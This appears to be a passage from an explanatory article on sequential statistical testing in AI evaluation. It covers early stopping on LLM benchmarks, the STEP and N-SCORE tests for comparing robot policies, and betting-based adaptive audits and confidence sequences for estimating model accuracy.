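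The equivalence rule carries the most risk. The paper defines it as stopping when the difference falls within the margin, but doesn't specify whether the whole interval has to fit. If the observed difference alone were enough, evaluators would often mistake different models for equivalent ones. For example, if two models score about 70%, truly differ by 5 points and have independent errors, the observed difference after 600 items would be under 2 points about 12% of the time, and the evaluator would call them equivalent at the first look. Requiring the whole interval to fit within ±2 points prevents this but takes far more items. The interval for a single score narrows to ±2 points after 30% of the benchmark, and the interval for a difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times as wide.

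The Pocock adjustment is mostly unnecessary with the precision rule, because ordinary intervals keep their coverage in large samples when the tester stops because of their width, as the first section explained. A design with a look after every batch up to 14,400 items has 139 looks, which raises the constant threshold to about 2.85. Intervals based on 2.85 are 45% wider than ordinary ones and need about twice as many items to reach the same width. If an evaluator only wants a score to within ±2.5 points, dropping the adjustment could bring the saving closer to 90% than 80%.

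Arviv and colleagues also write that a user can in principle stop "for any reason" and keep the statistical guarantees. This is true of the adjusted intervals at the planned looks. With Pocock's threshold, there is a 95% probability that all of these intervals contain the true difference, so the evaluator can stop at any of them for any reason. The guarantee doesn't cover looks between the planned ones, or extra items added because the result was close at the end. It also doesn't limit how often a test that stops early misses a real difference, so stopping without finding a difference is not evidence that two models are equal.

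### The comparison with a fixed test

IBM's sequential test separated 76% of the 1,000 pairs with 95% confidence, while a fixed test of 1,200 items separated 55%. But it could use up to 14,400 items per pair, twelve times as many as the fixed test. The 24% of pairs that it failed to separate used all 14,400, which alone adds about 3,500 items to the average per pair, nearly three times the fixed test's total.

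A fixed test on all 14,400 items would have outperformed both. It needs a z of only 1.96, so it could separate models about 0.8 points apart, while the sequential test needs a gap of about 1.2 points. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their fixed-sample method is more powerful for a given number of items. The sequential test uses far fewer items on easy pairs but fails to separate some of the close ones.

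They add that users can't see when the fixed test fails. That is true for someone who reads only the two scores, but an evaluator who runs the significance test on 1,200 items can see that the result isn't significant and run a new, larger test. The sequential design makes this easier because it includes the extra items from the start.

The experiments also do not correct for multiple comparisons, which the paper describes as a simplification. Five models form ten pairs. If all five were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would find at least one spurious difference nearly 30% of the time. A developer comparing one new model with five rivals could apply Bonferroni's correction and test each pair at 1%. With five looks, the correction raises Pocock's threshold from 2.413 to 2.986, and confirming the same observed difference then takes about 53% more items. The reported savings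 would shrink accordingly in any study meant to produce a fully correct ranking of many models.

### Why early winners look too good

Stopping on success exaggerates the estimate in medical studies, as it does on Fishtest. SISCER compares a study with one interim look to a researcher who reports the estimate from the first half alone if it is very large, and otherwise averages it with the estimate from the second half. This exaggerates the result on average because data from the second half can raise a low first estimate but are never used to correct a very high one.

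The size of the bias depends on how early the test can stop. Suppose a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, and a five-look Pocock test has 90% power to detect this. The test can stop at the first look only if the observed lead is at least 3 points. In the runs that stop there, the lead averages 3.7 points. An O'Brien–Fleming test almost never stops at the first look. It requires a lead of 3.1 points at the second look and 2.1 at the third, so large exaggerations are rarer.

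Medical studies that stopped early fit this pattern. In one, propranolol reduced deaths by 26.5%, more than the 21% the researchers had planned for. PANDA describes another, MAPAC, which tested mistletoe extract for advanced pancreatic cancer and stopped at its first interim look, after 220 of a planned 428 patients. Its designers had hoped for a hazard ratio (the relative risk of dying at any given time) of 0.71, and the study reported 0.49. We can't tell from these cases how much of the excess came from stopping early, because a study is also more likely to stop early when its treatment really does work better than expected.

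Regulators may discount results from trials stopped early. In the sabizabulin study, 78% of treated patients were alive after 60 days, compared with 59% on placebo, and the monitoring committee recommended stopping for success. The US Food and Drug Administration then raised concerns about the study's small size, the unusually high death rate on placebo, and differences in the other care the two groups received.

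Statisticians can correct the estimate, and the MAPAC researchers did so using stagewise ordering, which ranks possible outcomes first by how early the study stopped and then by z. Their estimate is the effect size that would put the actual result in the middle of this ranking. Over all runs of the design, it is too high as often as it is too low. But only stronger results at the first look rank above a first-look result, so the method returns the ordinary estimate when a study stops there. It therefore did not shrink MAPAC's figure. Because the correction works on average across early and late stops, readers should still expect exaggeration when a study stopped at the first look.

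After a benchmark test stops early, evaluators can run a fixed number of unused items and report the score on those alone. This removes the bias from early stopping but gives up some of the savings. A medical committee usually can't do the same, because it would have to keep patients on a placebo after the treatment had passed its threshold.

### Choosing among many models

Picking the best of many candidates similarly exaggerates scores, because the winner was probably lucky. In tuning experiments on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reporting the winner's score can overstate its performance and change which system a developer would deploy.

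A developer who only wants the best model doesn't need a precise score for every candidate. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced successive rejects, an elimination method in which the tester divides a fixed budget into phases and drops the worst remaining candidate after each one. With five models and a budget of 1,000 answers, the original schedule drops one model when each remaining model has answered 112 items, then again at 140, 186 and 279. The two finalists answer 279 items each, compared with 200 if all five shared the budget equally. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) reports that the method is still competitive with newer ones and looks for a better schedule of phases.

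Other methods differ in when they drop a candidate. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) describes a method that uses a statistical test after every round to compare the worst model with the next-worst. Using an ordinary 5% threshold at each round would be peeking, so the tester would need thresholds like Pocock's to state an error rate.

*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu et al., 2026) introduced Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), which adds paired comparisons by having all the surviving models answer the same questions. If two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them, so the tester needs half as many questions to tell them apart. The method has no settings to tune, and its performance guarantees improve as the models become more alike. On 15 standard benchmarks,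 it had a lower average error rate than every other method tested, and it can cut the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three.

Unlike a group-sequential test, elimination with a fixed budget always produces a winner, even if the two finalists are equally good, and gives no measure of confidence in the choice. Ling and colleagues note that such methods redistribute the budget instead of reducing it. The saving comes from being able to start with a smaller budget, and the tester has to guess how small it can be.

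*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) presents a method that can also determine when to stop. For each candidate, it calculates an index, the lowest rival score at which further testing of that candidate is no longer worth the cost. The index is high if the candidate looks promising, still has an uncertain score, or is cheap to test. The next batch of items goes to the candidate with the highest index, and testing ends when that candidate has already answered every item.

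In experiments with between 103 and 1,500 candidates per task, this rule typically stopped after 1–10% of the cost of testing every candidate on every item, when further testing was improving the choice only a little. The theory behind the rule concerns the best average balance of quality and cost under a simplified model of the scores, so it does not limit the chance of picking the wrong candidate. The researchers also set the weight on cost using the same benchmarks, but a developer with a new task would have to choose it without knowing the answers.

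## Comparing robot policies in a few dozen trials

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Developers train many policies by imitation, in which the policy learns to copy the movements of a person who operates the robot through a task many times. To test whether a new policy beats an old one, someone has to lay out the objects, start the robot, watch it and reset the objects for each trial. Researchers therefore tend to run only 10 to 60 trials per policy.

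*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test developed at Toyota Research Institute and Princeton University for comparing two robot policies in a few dozen pass/fail trials. Testing stops once the results show which policy is better. STEP uses exact probabilities, whereas the z thresholds in the IBM experiments rely on a large-sample approximation that is unreliable with only 20 trials.

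### Two unknown success rates

When an evaluator tests whether one success rate is above 50%, the null hypothesis contains every rate up to 50%. The false positive rate is highest at exactly 50%, because a weaker model is less likely to pass the test. The evaluator can therefore set the cut-off with a single calculation at that rate.

When the evaluator compares two policies, the null hypothesis includes every pair of success rates in which the new policy is no better. Pairs in which it is clearly worse cause few false positives, so the main concern is pairs in which the two rates are equal. There is one such pair for every rate from 0% to 100%.

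When two policies are equally good, the chance that one takes a large lead depends on their shared success rate. With 50 trials per policy, the new policy leads by five or more successes in only 2% of comparisons if both succeed 5% of the time, but in 18% if both succeed half the time. The evaluator doesn't know the shared rate, so a valid test has to keep its false positive rate within the limit at every possible rate. STEP checks about 100 rates, spaced closely enough that the error between them is negligible.

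### How STEP builds its stopping rule

At each step, the evaluator runs one trial of each policy. STEP then uses only three numbers: the new policy's successes, the baseline's successes, and the number of steps so far. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of steps and an error limit, and STEP calculates in advance which combinations of successes should end the test at each step.

STEP spreads the error limit over the steps, much as alpha spending does in clinical trials. By default every step gets the same share, so with a 5% limit and a maximum of 50 steps, each step releases 0.1 percentage points of risk. At every step, the cumulative false positive risk can't exceed the total released so far. Within that constraint, STEP chooses the largest possible set of results that end the test. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

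To illustrate one step of the calculation with a very small test, suppose the maximum is five trials per policy, the limit is 5%, and the evaluator first checks the results after three trials of each, when 3% has been released. A score of 3–1 means three successes for the new policy and one for the baseline.

| Score | Probability if both rates are 50% | Probability if both rates are 60% | Chance of stopping |
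|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 100% |
| 3–1 | 4.7% | 6.2% | 15% |
| 2–0 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 15% |
| Any smaller lead | | | 0% |

Stopping at 3–0 uses at most 1.6 points of the budget. The remaining 1.4 points are too few to stop every time at 3–1 or 2–0, but STEP can stop at a score with some probability. If the evaluator stopped at 3–1 31% of the time and never at 2–0, the risk would be exactly 3% when both rates are 50%, but 3.3% when both are 60%, which is over the limit. Dividing the chance equally between the two scores keeps the risk at or below 3% whenever the two rates are equal.

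STEP then removes the runs that have stopped, calculates the probability of each score after the fourth trial, and solves the same problem with 4% released. The test ends in favour of the baseline at the same scores with the two policies' results swapped. Unlike the calculations of whether another trial is worth its cost, STEP requires no prior or estimate of losses.

### Simulated comparisons

Snyder and colleagues simulated 45 pairs of success rates, from 5% against 15% up to 85% against 95%, with 5,000 runs per pair and a maximum of 500 trials per policy. They compared STEP with two other sequential tests. One, developed by the statistician Tze Leung Lai, also has a maximum length but relies on a large-sample approximation. The other, SAVI (safe, anytime-valid inference), lets the evaluator continue for as long as they like. They also ran an ideal SPRT that was given both true success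 rates, which a real evaluator wouldn't know.

The check for false positives used 400 further simulated runs for each pair, with the two policies equally good. Barnard's test, a standard fixed-sample test for comparing two success rates, exceeded its 5% limit when applied repeatedly as results came in, while the sequential methods stayed within theirs. This is a coarse check, since over 400 runs a test with a true rate of 5% would typically show anything from 3% to 7%, but STEP's guarantee comes from the calculation rather than the simulation.

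When the policies' success rates were 30 points apart, all the sequential methods stopped at about the same time. At gaps of 10 points, SAVI missed many more real differences when the success rates were near 50%, and Lai's test was slow when they were near 0% or 100%. STEP did well in both cases.

No method could make up for having very few trials. With at most 100 trials per policy, even the ideal test detected the hardest 10-point differences less than half the time.

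### Results on real robots

Snyder and colleagues then applied the tests to recorded trials of physical robots to find when each test would have stopped. The ranges below cover tests with maximum lengths from 50 to 500 trials per policy.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | STEP would stop after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel: less training v more | 56% v 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
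| Wiping up a spill: unfamiliar objects v familiar | 28% v 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: more clutter v less | 59% v 68% | 100 | undecided |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: Octo v OpenVLA | 68% v 76% | 100 | undecided |

Octo and OpenVLA are two publicly available robot models. The second and third rows each compare one policy with itself under different conditions, which works the same way as comparing two policies.

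For the towel task, the last 27 to 31 trials of each policy did not change the verdict. However, the 50 trials used just five starting arrangements ten times each, so they may amount to fewer than 50 independent results, and the verdict may not hold for other arrangements.

A further experiment compared two versions of Octo on three simulated tasks. The table gives the trials per policy that each method needed.

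| Task | Success rates | STEP | SAVI | Lai | Ideal SPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8% v 39% | 36 | 33 | 36 | 26 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40% v 56% | 131 | 192 | 125 | 128 |
| Stacking cubes | 0% v 3% | 225 | 329 | 417 | 135 |
| Total | | 392 | 554 | 578 | 289 |

STEP needed 32% fewer trials than Lai's test, the paper's headline saving. The whole saving came from the cube task, where successes are so rare that the large-sample approximation works badly. The trial totals also come from a single sequence of results. When the researchers generated 400 new sequences with the same success rates, STEP needed 499 trials on average, SAVI 606 and Lai's test 672, an average saving of 18% over SAVI and 26% over Lai's test.

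All the methods could have stopped sooner if the researchers had run each test at a 3% limit. They used 1% for each of the three tasks to get an overall limit of 3%. But they wanted to show that one version was better on all three tasks, so they needed no correction, just as a developer who must clear all ten dangerous capabilities before release needs none.

### What unlimited testing costs

SAVI's guarantee holds however long the evaluator continues, so the method has to reserve some false positive risk for looks that an evaluator with a fixed budget will never take. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives figures for a moderate effect and a maximum of 100 measurements.

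| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test, applied once at the end | 91% |
| Unlimited sequential test, size of the effect known | 79% |
| Unlimited sequential test, size of the effect estimated along the way | 47% |

They also prove that an evaluator with a known maximum can avoid this loss. The evaluator chooses an ordinary fixed-sample test and, as results arrive, calculates the chance that the test will end in a rejection if the null hypothesis is true. According to a 1982 result they cite, stopping once this chance exceeds a level γ keeps the false positive rate at or below α/γ.

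The evaluator from the first section needs 59 passes in 100 trials, which gives a false positive rate of 4.4%. If γ is 90%, the rate rises to at most 4.9%, even with a check after every trial. The evaluator could stop after 60 trials if the model had passed 43, because a model with a success rate of 50% would have a 92% chance of getting the other 16 passes in the last 40 trials. If that chance never reaches 90% before the last trial, the test runs to the end, so its power is no lower than the fixed test's.

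*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a sequential testing procedure that works with any fixed-sample test. The paper reports that the procedure has near-optimal power and needs substantially fewer samples when the null hypothesis is false.

An evaluator who sets a maximum number of trials can't validly continue past it. By its last step STEP has used up its allowed false-positive risk, so adding 50 trials to an undecided test would be peeking. A researcher who might get more robot time should therefore set a high maximum from the start, which adds relatively few trials on average. In simulated repeats of the towel comparison, STEP stopped after an average of 19 trials per policy with a maximum of 50, and after 28 with a maximum of 500.

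### Partial credit

A policy that completes nine-tenths of a task and one that never moves both score zero on a pass/fail test. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential comparison to partial scores with a method called N-SCORE. It starts a running measure of evidence at 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − baseline's score)

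where scores run from 0 to 1 and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from earlier results. If ξ is 0.5, and the new policy completes five of six steps while the baseline completes two, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.25. With a 5% error limit, the evaluator declares the new policy better when the measure reaches 20. The measure is an e-process, so this limit holds at any stopping time.

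The researchers replayed trials from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), a Toyota study that compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task. The table gives the number of trials needed for five simulated and five physical tasks. The totals include both policies' trials and count an undecided test at its full length.

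| Method | Simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample test | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, pass/fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, pass/fail | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| Older general method, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

Partial credit cut the number of trials by 53% in simulation and 24% on physical robots compared with STEP. In an apple-slicing task, pass/fail results were still inconclusive after 50 trials per policy, but partial scores settled the comparison after 29. The savings came from the scores, since an older method that also accepts partial credit did about as well as N-SCORE. STEP was still the fastest on pass/fail data, because N-SCORE allows unlimited testing and leaves part of its risk budget unused.

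N-SCORE did better than the older method in a comparison of four policies from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test policies on their own robots. Using continuous progress scores, it told all four apart in 1,419 trials. The older method used 1,881 and couldn't tell two of them apart.

A policy with a higher average partial score may still finish the task less often than another, and someone who needs finished work should prefer the one that finishes more often. Partial scores also depend on more human judgements. When Barreiros and colleagues had other people recheck about 27% of their physical trials, the new answers differed from the originals on success in 2.3% of cases and on the detailed questions in 6.3%.

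Like STEP, N-SCORE assumes independent trials, but researchers often start both policies from the same arrangement of objects. If one policy tends to succeed where the other fails, the difference between them varies more than the tests assume, and the false positive rate can exceed its limit. When the data already exist, Snyder and colleagues suggest keeping only one policy's result from each arrangement, chosen at random. This removes the problem but discards half the trials.

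### Choosing after an undecided test

As in the benchmark comparisons at IBM, a test can end undecided even when one policy is better. OpenVLA succeeded in 76% of its carrot trials and Octo in 68%, and an ordinary 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in Octo's favour to 20 points in OpenVLA's.

If the two policies cost the same to run and a wrong choice does little harm, it makes sense to choose OpenVLA. The 5% limit is meant to prevent false claims of improvement, and someone who only has to pick a policy can choose the one with the better record. If switching is expensive, it may be wiser to keep the current policy until there is stronger evidence.

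A buyer shouldn't treat the undecided result of the clutter comparison as evidence that the robot copes with clutter. The observed success rates, 59% with more clutter and 68% with less, are compatible with a fall of more than 20 points. Settling the question would take far more trials. If the true rates matched those observed in the carrot comparisons, even the ideal test would have only about a 50% chance of reaching a verdict with 200 trials per policy, and would need about 500 for an 80% chance.

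Researchers can support a claim of little or no difference between policies by running enough trials to rule out a large difference. In *The Gaussian Is Enough*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026) used STEP to study policies that produce movements by gradually refining random noise. They concluded that starting from an informed guess instead of noise mostly doesn't help when adapting a pretrained policy to a new task. On physical robots, four of the five variants were statistically indistinguishable after 250 trials each, and the fifth was worse.

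Those physical trials are weak evidence that the variants perform equally well. With ten pairs to compare and success rates near 50%, a fixed-sample test of that size would miss a true difference of 10 points more than half the time. The simulations are much stronger evidence, because they had 1,600 trials per variant for each amount of training data and would almost never miss a difference that large. For most amounts of training data, the simulations showed no variant to be better than random noise.

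With many policies, some pairs will probably remain undecided. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks the policies it can separate and leaves the rest tied. It divides the error limit among the pairs and, once a pair is settled, passes that pair's share to the others under rules fixed before testing, whereas Bonferroni's correction keeps the shares fixed. It also gives more trials to policies in unsettled comparisons. With four RoboArena policies, it needed about half as many trials as Bonferroni's correction. In simulations, it needed 8% fewer trials for five policies and 37% fewer for ten.

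AnyRank also ranked seven RoboArena policies with a 10% error limit. After 5,106 trials, it could identify the worst two but could not separate the top five. RoboArena's leaderboard uses a method that always gives a complete order, and two pairs of those five had swapped places on it since trial 2,450. Someone choosing among the five would do better to compare price or speed than leaderboard rank.

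## Audits in which the tester chooses each next case

In the robot comparisons, researchers repeated a set task until one policy was clearly better. An auditor looking for weak spots in an AI system usually chooses cases (single items, each tried once) along the way, trying something similar where the system struggles and stopping when satisfied or out of money. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that developers often test with only 10 to 50 cases chosen this way.

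Pocock's thresholds require planned looks at the data, and STEP requires a maximum number of trials. Neither lets the tester choose the next item based on earlier results. E-processes, which N-SCORE uses to compare robots, have none of these restrictions.

### Evidence as winnings from bets

Suppose a developer claims that its system answers at least 90% of questions correctly, and an auditor suspects that the true figure is 70%. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets all of it on each answer. An error multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

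If the system's accuracy is 90%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1. If the accuracy is 95%, the auditor loses an average of 11% of the stake per answer. The auditor can therefore expect to make money only if the developer's claim is false. With a 5% error limit, the auditor rejects the claim when the stake reaches 20.

| Errors | Enough to reject the claim within |
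|---|---|
| 3 | 4 answers |
| 4 | 9 answers |
| 5 | 14 answers |
| 6 | 20 answers |

Three straight errors, for example, bring the stake to 27. Four errors and five correct answers bring it to 23.

The stake in this game is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one whenever the tester stops. It is also the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, except that the test here has only an upper limit. According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), betting by the likelihood ratio makes the stake grow fastest in the long run if the suspected accuracy is right. If the system is 70% accurate, Wald's formula gives an average of about 20 answers before the stake reaches 20.

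### Why the auditor can stop at any time

By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose α = 0.05 and the auditor stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, or when the cases run out. The expected stake at that point is at most 1, and the stake is never negative. If it reached 20 in more than 5% of runs, those runs alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

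The 5% error rate covers the whole run, so the auditor can check the results after every answer without raising it. Stopping early is the same as betting nothing on later answers, and no strategy can make fair bets profitable on average. The auditor can also change the size of the bet or the kind of question, as long as the null hypothesis still implies at least 90% accuracy on the next question.

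The auditor still has to choose each case and bet before seeing the answer, and then count the result. An auditor who abandons a losing game and starts again with a stake of 1 has another 5% chance of a false rejection.

*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that Ville's inequality applies to the highest value the stake has reached. If an auditor rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches 20, the rejection still holds if the stake later falls to 5. But an auditor who continues the same game in a second study has only 5 left to bet.

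An auditor whose budget runs out at a stake of 10 can still make a final random draw and reject the claim with probability 10/20, using the randomised form of Ville's inequality in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023). The error rate stays within 5% because the chance of rejection is never more than a twentieth of the final stake, whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. But few developers would accept a verdict that depended on a random draw.

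A fixed bet can also miss a false claim. The bet on 70% grows in the long run only if the true accuracy is below about 81%. A system with 85% accuracy falls short of the developer's claim, but an auditor would usually lose money against it with this bet. Auditors can reduce this problem by basing each bet on the accuracy estimated from earlier answers. As in the robot comparisons, being free to continue indefinitely also reduces the test's power somewhat.

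### From Ville to e-processes

Jean Ville connected probability with betting strategies in 1939. Wald's likelihood ratio of the 1940s can be read as a gambler's wealth. In 1967 Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences, which apply the same idea to estimates. Robbins later worked with David Siegmund and Tze Leung Lai on tests that continue until they reject a false hypothesis.

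According to Ramdas and colleagues, this work was a small niche until about 2017, when several researchers found general ways to test hypotheses that allow many probability distributions. Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen developed one of these, "safe testing". Aaditya Ramdas and others developed e-processes for problems in which no simple likelihood ratio exists. In one approach, the tester plays a separate game against each part of the null hypothesis and reports only the lowest stake.

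Ramdas and colleagues argue that e-processes suit the way scientists work. In a 1947 review of Wald's book, the statistician George Barnard pointed out that experimenters deliberate after each batch of results about whether to stop, continue or change the experiment. A stopping rule written in advance does not allow this.

### Two hypotheses about one search

An auditor who seeks out hard cases can't use the results to estimate a system's average accuracy, so Zhou and colleagues test two hypotheses instead.

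The hypothesis about the model is that no sizeable subgroup of cases has a success rate below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, "sizeable" means at least 5% of all cases. The auditor's hypothesis is that the search will find such a subgroup within a budget of m cases and then keep choosing failing subgroups.

To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor repeatedly picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will do worse than the threshold. If no subgroup is failing, every bet is fair or unfavourable, whatever order the auditor chooses, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the stake does grow that much, the auditor can conclude, at a 5% error limit, that at least one subgroup is failing.

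The guarantee depends on drawing cases at random. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a system always fails the same 0.5% of cases and passes the rest. The hypothesis being tested is true, because even in the worst 5% of cases the system gets 90% right. But an auditor who knew three of the failing cases could try them in a row and wrongly reject the hypothesis. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a red team that writes its own attacks one at a time, unless the team can treat them as random draws from a sizeable subgroup.

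Zhou and colleagues discuss a similar problem with auditors who generate their own test cases. A weakness found this way may be rarer in real use than the 5% minimum, and finding none is evidence only about the kinds of cases the auditor generates. They recommend describing such an audit in terms of how the auditor produced the cases.

### Betting while still learning

An auditor rarely knows at the start which subgroup is weak, and early bets on subgroups where the model performs well shrink the stake. With the multipliers from the first example, 30 correct answers in a row reduce the stake to about 0.0005. The auditor would then need ten straight errors, instead of three, to reach 20.

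Zhou and colleagues get around this by dividing the stake among many possible starting times. If the auditor has held back 1% of the stake for bets that start at case 31, seven straight errors from that point are enough. This flexibility leaves the auditor with less money to bet on every other starting time.

One audit method uses bets that adapt to the failure rate seen so far. An automated auditor chooses the cases. It turns each case's text into a list of numbers and trains small neural networks on these to predict where the system will fail, retraining them after every result. If it predicts that the worst 5% of cases fall below the threshold, it samples from them. Otherwise, it explores.

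### Why a pass has to wait

A tester can end the audit as soon as they find a failure, but Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance of a valid test passing the system before the budget of m cases is spent is at most the error limit, even if the search would never find a failure. With a 5% limit, a tester could do as well by ignoring the results and passing 5% of systems at random.

The proof compares two searches that choose the same subgroups up to case m − 1. From case m onwards, one finds a failing subgroup and keeps choosing it, while the other finds none. No test can distinguish the searches before case m, so a test that often passed the system before then in the unsuccessful search would do so equally often in the successful one, which would break its error limit.

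The auditor therefore starts a second stake of 1 at case m and bets that the system will do better than the threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer can multiply this stake by at most 1/0.85, or 1.18, so reaching 20 takes at least 19 correct answers in a row. With a budget of 40 cases, the earliest possible pass is at case 58.

A larger budget makes the audit stricter because the tester can try more cases to find a weakness. Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing a higher budget for high-risk uses, or matching it to the number of cases a typical user might try.

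### A pass depends on the auditor

The two hypotheses can't both be true, since a search can't settle on a failing subgroup that doesn't exist. Each test can therefore use the full 5% limit without a correction. But both hypotheses are false when a weakness exists and the search misses it. Passing a flawed system in this case is not a statistical error, because the conclusion that the search failed is correct.

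Even as a statement about the search, a pass shows only that at least one subgroup chosen from case m onwards meets the threshold. The tester may have come across failing subgroups without continuing to test them.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system if the auditor's search eventually homes in on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. A simple strategy that meets this condition is to sample cases at random and use the results to learn which kinds fail. But the theorem holds only as the number of cases grows without limit, so it doesn't give the probability that a good auditor will find a given weakness in 40 cases.

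### Planted weaknesses and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues' first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They simulated the answers of a system that was weak in chemistry and set the threshold at 85%. The system's chemistry accuracy was 25–40% in the most severe version and 60–77% in the mildest, while its accuracy in the other two subjects stayed at or above the threshold. Each audit could use up to 250 cases, and they ran each setting 100 times.

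Combining adaptive choice, adaptive bets and a divided stake detected the weaknesses most often. An auditor who knew the weakness perfectly needed only 15 to 25 cases. The paper's headline figure of 20 cases matches this ideal auditor's result, so it is the best a real auditor could expect.

Auditors with a fixed sampling plan did much worse and often passed the flawed systems. This can happen when a plan mixes weak subjects with strong ones. If accuracy is 70% in chemistry and 95% in the other two subjects, an auditor who samples all three equally finds that about 87% of answers are correct, which is above the threshold.

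When the system had no weakness, every method passed it at a high rate and none reported a weakness that wasn't there. The better auditors took longer to pass it because they kept finding the subgroups where it did relatively badly. The system here had at least an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when an auditor hand-picks cases that always fail.

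The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts on 88% of these, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 83%, and 11 categories fell below it. They repeated each audit 40 times with up to 400 cases.

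The same combination of methods again rejected the model's hypothesis most often and after the fewest cases, apart from an auditor that already knew which categories were weak. The automated auditor had no list of weak categories, but it learned from the text of the notes and the category definitions to sample those categories more often.

In this experiment, the model's hypothesis was false almost by definition. Any set of cases counts as a subgroup, including the roughly 270 comparisons (12% of the total) on which the system disagreed with the experts, where its accuracy is zero. For a fixed set of answers like this one, the hypothesis could be true only if the overall error rate were below 1%. The useful finding is that the auditor could find a weak group from the text, because a developer can act on "the system often misses patients' contacts" but not on a list of unrelated mistakes.

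### Confidence sequences for an average score

An evaluator who wants a model's average score can still choose questions adaptively, as long as the calculation accounts for how likely each question was to be chosen. A confidence sequence then gives an interval after every answer, and with a stated probability, usually 95%, all of these intervals contain the true score.

The evaluator can build a confidence interval that is updated after each case by betting against every possible score at once. The evaluator plays one game against 90%, another against 89%, and so on, starting each with a stake of 1. The interval consists of the scores whose games have never reached 20. By Ville's inequality, the game against the true score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the true score stays in the interval throughout at least 95% of runs.

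Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. With one standard formula for pass/fail scores, the interval after 1,000 trials is ±4.8 percentage points. An ordinary 95% interval after the same number of trials is ±3.1 points when the success rate is near 50%.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use earlier models' results to make the intervals narrow faster. A statistical model uses those results to predict the new model's chance of answering each question correctly, and updates its predictions after every answer. The evaluator uses these predictions to choose questions and to place bets.

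Suppose the predicted average is 80%, and the evaluator draws a question at random for which the prediction is 60%. The estimate from this one question is the predicted average plus the prediction's error. That is 80% + (100% − 60%) = 120% if the model answers correctly, and 80% + (0% − 60%) = 20% if it doesn't. A single estimate can be an impossible score, but the errors over all questions average to the difference between the true score and the predicted one, so the estimate is right on average even if every prediction is wrong. If a question is half as likely to be drawn as it would be in a uniform draw, its error counts double.

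### When earlier models mislead

The intervals stay valid even if the records are misleading, as long as the evaluator fixes each prediction before seeing the answer and gives every question some chance of selection. But misleading records make the intervals narrow more slowly, so the evaluator needs more questions.

How much wrong predictions slow the audit depends on the type of bet. Hsu and Shekhar compare the method just described with one that turns the predictions into likelihood ratios. The likelihood-ratio method is the best possible if the predictions are perfect, but wrong predictions directly reduce its winnings, whereas in the first method they mainly add noise.

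Concentrating on a few informative questions forces the evaluator to make smaller bets. A rarely selected question gets a large weight when it comes up, so with a large bet the evaluator could lose everything on one answer. If the least likely question has a twentieth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, the largest safe bet against a score of 50% is about one-fourteenth as large.

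Hsu and Shekhar tested both methods on simulated new models, using 500 questions and records from MMLU-Pro. The earlier models averaged 26%. One simulated model resembled them, while others scored much higher or tended to fail different questions. The intervals narrowed more slowly for the models that differed most, including one that scored 94%. This slowdown matters for frontier evaluations because the new model is often much stronger than earlier ones.

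No method of choosing questions was best in every case. With the simpler bets, drawing questions uniformly at random was competitive throughout, and it beat adaptive choice even when the researchers gave the adaptive method the true probability of a correct answer to each question.

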